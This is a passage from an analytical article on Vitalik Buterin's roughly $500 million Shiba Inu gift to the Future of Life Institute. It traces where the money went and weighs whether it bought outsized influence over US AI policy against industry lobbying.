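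In October 2023, Politico reported that a different funder, Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Fortune). Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Schumer's main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow, as did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows, and their salaries are not lobbying expenses.

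The fellows are evidence about Open Philanthropy's influence, not about the Buterin gift. Open Philanthropy has given FLI only $1.9 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on FLI, or about 0.3% of the value FLI recorded for Buterin's gift. But a claim about AI safety advocates in general has to account for both funders' money. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). One group it funded, the Center for AI Safety, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

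### What the gift was worth

Three figures for the gift are in circulation:

- **$665.9 million** (often given as $665.8 million) is the value FLI put on its non-cash donations in 2021, according to Intellispect, a site that reproduces tax returns.
- **$549.5 million** is FLI's total revenue for 2021. It consists of $670.5 million in donations and $2.6 million in investment income, minus a $123.6 million loss on asset sales.
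- **About $500 million** is what FLI raised by selling the tokens, by Buterin's account.

The last figure is the best guide to what FLI could spend. The gift was in Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent Buterin half the supply to promote it. He sold some, then split the rest between FLI and an Indian Covid relief fund. The Indian fund's share had a face value of more than $1 billion, but the head of the exchange Crypto.com told Fortune (2021) that its real value was probably much lower. SHIB had so few buyers that selling that many tokens quickly would have pushed the price down.

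FLI's tax returns make Buterin's figure plausible. FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022, according to ProPublica. It raised about $542 million from the tokens if only the 2021 loss came from selling them, or about $452 million if both losses did.

### Where the money went

FLI's total assets fell from $537.2 million at the end of 2021 to $11.8 million a year later. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* and the accompanying accounts explain the fall, here in net assets (assets minus debts):

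| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Net assets, start of 2022 | $537,063,467 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | +$4,379,412 |
| Grants to charitable organisations | −$372,709,520 |
| FLI's own programmes and management | −$6,329,533 |
| Investment losses | −$150,826,323 |
| Net assets, end of 2022 | $11,577,503 |

FLI's largest traceable grant is $162,587,667 to set up the Lightcone Foundation, a sister organisation. Kindora, a site for grant seekers, dates it to 2025, but that must be wrong, because the sum is more than three times what FLI spent that year. Lightcone's 2022 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, records exactly the same sum from related organisations. Tegmark, Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, all FLI directors, ran Lightcone.

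Another $25,025,000 went to the Future of Life Foundation, whose president is Aguirre, according to Cause IQ. That leaves about $185 million in grants. Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists selected grants totaling only $3.7 million, and the recipients of most of the rest are unconfirmed. FLI has said that most of Buterin's donation was converted to an endowment, so some of the remaining grant money may be in another related fund.

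Some of the money is now very hard to trace. Lightcone's only grant in 2022 was $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone can recommend later grants from this fund, but the foundation's public tax return does not link grants to individual funds. FLI had given the same foundation $10 million in 2021.

Money has also flowed back to FLI. The Future of Life Institute's accounts for 2025 name Lightcone as the source of $45.2 million, more than 99% of that year's donations. The Future of Life Institute's accounts for 2023 and 2024 don't name the donor of the investments it received, but the pattern is similar:

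| Year | Investments donated, or grants from Lightcone | All other donations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 |
| 2024 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 |
| 2025 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 |

The 2023 investments very probably came from the endowment too. InfluenceWatch, citing FLI's entry in the EU's lobbying register, gives FLI's 2023 income as $624,714, exactly the amount left after subtracting the donated investments, so FLI evidently did not count them as new income.

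The argument that Buterin's gift bought influence has four premises: the gift is very large, it pays for lobbying, the lobbying shapes policy, and the result is harmful.

### The gift is very large

FLI's revenue in 2020 was $482,479. Even at $500 million, the gift was more than 1,000 times that. It also freed FLI from having to raise money every year, which matters because an advocacy group's donors can otherwise threaten to withdraw their support. FLI credits the gift with helping to guarantee its independence.

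The best objection is that the gift is a stock of money, not a yearly budget. FLI spent about $16 million in 2023 and $17 million in 2024, much of it on work unrelated to Washington. Its grants over the years have supported research on nuclear war, a news project and biodiversity conservation. The premise is still true, but the headline figure is much larger than the amount FLI had available for federal advocacy in any one year.

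### It pays for lobbying

FLI could hardly have paid for its 2024 lobbying without the gift. Donations from all other sources that year came to $86,620, well below the unconfirmed lobbying figure of $310,000. That figure is also about two-thirds of the $468,809 FLI spent in total in 2020, before the gift. The case is weaker for 2023, when one person gave $600,000, which might have covered that year's lobbying.

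But the $310,000 FLI spent on registered lobbying is only about 0.06% of the $500 million gift, and tax rules for charities would prevent FLI from spending most of the gift on lobbying.

FLI's early lobbying spending also appears to have been small. Its 2021 tax return lists no lobbying fees, although ProPublica's list of filings suggests that its first lobbying team may have been working by early that year. Either the team started later or FLI reported the fees on another line, perhaps among the $1.5 million of "other" fees for services. In 2022 FLI spent about $176,000 on legal and other professional services, which probably included any lobbying firm's fees. It spent about $220,000 on staff for US advocacy, half of what it spent on staff for EU advocacy.

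Critics can make a stronger case by counting FLI's wider policy work, which cost $5.3 million in 2024. That figure is a reasonable measure of FLI's attempts to influence policy, but it includes work outside Washington.

### The lobbying shapes policy

FLI claims some influence in Washington. In its 2022 report, it says it contributed to the Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation Act, a bipartisan bill on the government's readiness for extreme disasters. Congress passed a version of the act in the December 2022 defence bill. FLI also says it worked with NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework, where it pressed for more attention to extreme risks.

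Neither example is strong evidence that lobbyists won anything. The disaster bill is not among the eight bills in FLI's early filings, so FLI's own staff may have done that work. The NIST framework is voluntary, and many other groups commented on it. Organisations also have an incentive to overstate their role in successes.

The best argument that the gift did not buy influence is that Congress did not adopt FLI's main requests, such as licensing and strict liability. As of early 2026, Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. FLI could still have had subtler influence, such as making officials take extreme risks more seriously or helping to stop a bill. The Senate's 2025 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws suited FLI, but so many state officials and other groups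 opposed the moratorium that no one can isolate FLI's effect.

The scale of industry lobbying makes it even less likely that the gift bought outsized influence. TIME reported in 2024 that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on federal lobbying in 2023. According to Lazzaro, those four companies and Apple spent a combined total of nearly $69 million in 2022.

These totals overstate AI lobbying because they cover every issue. Amazon, for example, also lobbies on taxes, labour law and government cloud contracts. A widely quoted OpenSecrets figure of $957 million for 2023 has the same problem, because it includes all lobbying spending by groups that lobbied on AI. But even if the four companies in TIME's report had devoted only 1% of their lobbying to AI, they would have spent at least $400,000 on it, more than FLI's unconfirmed total for 2024.

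Counts of lobbyists avoid some of these difficulties. For *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, Public Citizen searched House filings for AI and related terms and found 3,410 lobbyists for 566 clients in 2023. Corporations and corporate-aligned trade groups hired 85% of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 81. FLI's listings up to early 2024 include seven lobbyists across two teams, so even if all seven had worked in 2023, they would have been about 0.2% of the total.

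The 3,410 figure counts each lobbyist once per client, so it represents only 2,136 people. It also counts a lobbyist who raised AI once in the year the same as one who worked on nothing else. The corporate lobbyists didn't all want the same thing, either. Only about 20% worked for technology clients, and a bank or hospital may have had no view on FLI's licensing plan. The 85% figure is good evidence that companies had much more access than nonprofits, but it doesn't show that they were united against FLI.

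The imbalance continued as AI lobbying grew. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. Their method, which also covers data centres, gives 2,210 for 2023, so the number rose by about 62% in two years. Corporate interests accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings in 2025.

Tanglis and O'Grady blame this surge for the lack of federal regulation. Their evidence shows who was lobbying, but not what Congress would have done without that lobbying. The argument about Buterin's money has the same gap. Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no industry opposes.

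### The result is harmful

One of critics' two main complaints about FLI's effect on policy is that attention to future catastrophes distracts from present problems such as job losses. Politico's sources similarly feared that Open Philanthropy's fellows, by focusing on long-term risks, would delay rules that constrain technology companies now.

The other complaint is that strict rules would help the largest companies. A licence requires roughly the same legal and testing work from a small developer as from a large one, so it burdens start-ups more. Developers of open models face an extra difficulty, because they cannot recall or shut down copies that others have downloaded. The example thresholds FLI published in June 2024 partly support the critics, since they would have covered even Meta's small Llama 3 model, which is free to download.

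Some evidence suggests that FLI was not serving big companies. FLI states on its website's *Finances* page that it takes no donations from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks). Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which FLI supported. This is not conclusive, since a company may oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals even more.

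The best objection is that some loss of competition could be worth accepting if advanced AI is as dangerous as FLI believes. Governments already accept this tradeoff in aviation and medicine, where safety rules keep many small firms out. But if the risk of catastrophe is tiny, FLI's proposals would do a lot of harm for little benefit. People who disagree about that risk will disagree about whether FLI's influence is harmful, regardless of how much influence it has.

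### Buterin's criticism of FLI

In March 2026 Buterin distanced himself from FLI's political work in a post on X. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, he wrote that he gave the tokens because he liked FLI's plans on biological, nuclear and AI risks, and its work on peace and on helping people find the truth. He had not expected FLI to raise nearly as much from them as it did. He thought FLI later turned to cultural and political action.

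Buterin worries most that large, well-funded political campaigns can have unintended results and solve problems "in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". He fears that governments could ban open-source AI or back a single approved company. He also thinks that training models to refuse dangerous requests is a weak protection because users can get around it. He prefers to fund defensive technology, and points to about $40 million he has committed to secure hardware and related systems.

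According to Buterin, FLI justified the change by arguing that artificial general intelligence had come closer since 2021 and that FLI needed to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. The industry's spending gives that argument some support. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports AI-friendly candidates, has received more than $140 million since its launch in August 2025, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry's spending doesn't answer Buterin's objection that a well-funded campaign for AI safety could itself lead to bad laws.

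FLI's accounts support Buterin's claim of a shift, but they don't show a complete break. FLI had worked on AI policy since 2017 and already employed a full-time policy director in 2021. Its spending on media and outreach rose from about $660,000 in 2022 to $5.8 million in 2025.

Buterin cannot use the gift to change FLI's course, because he gave it without conditions and FLI states that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. His criticism is therefore good evidence that he did not buy influence for himself. Any influence from the money belongs mainly to the directors of FLI and Lightcone, who decide how to spend it and can continue without new donors.
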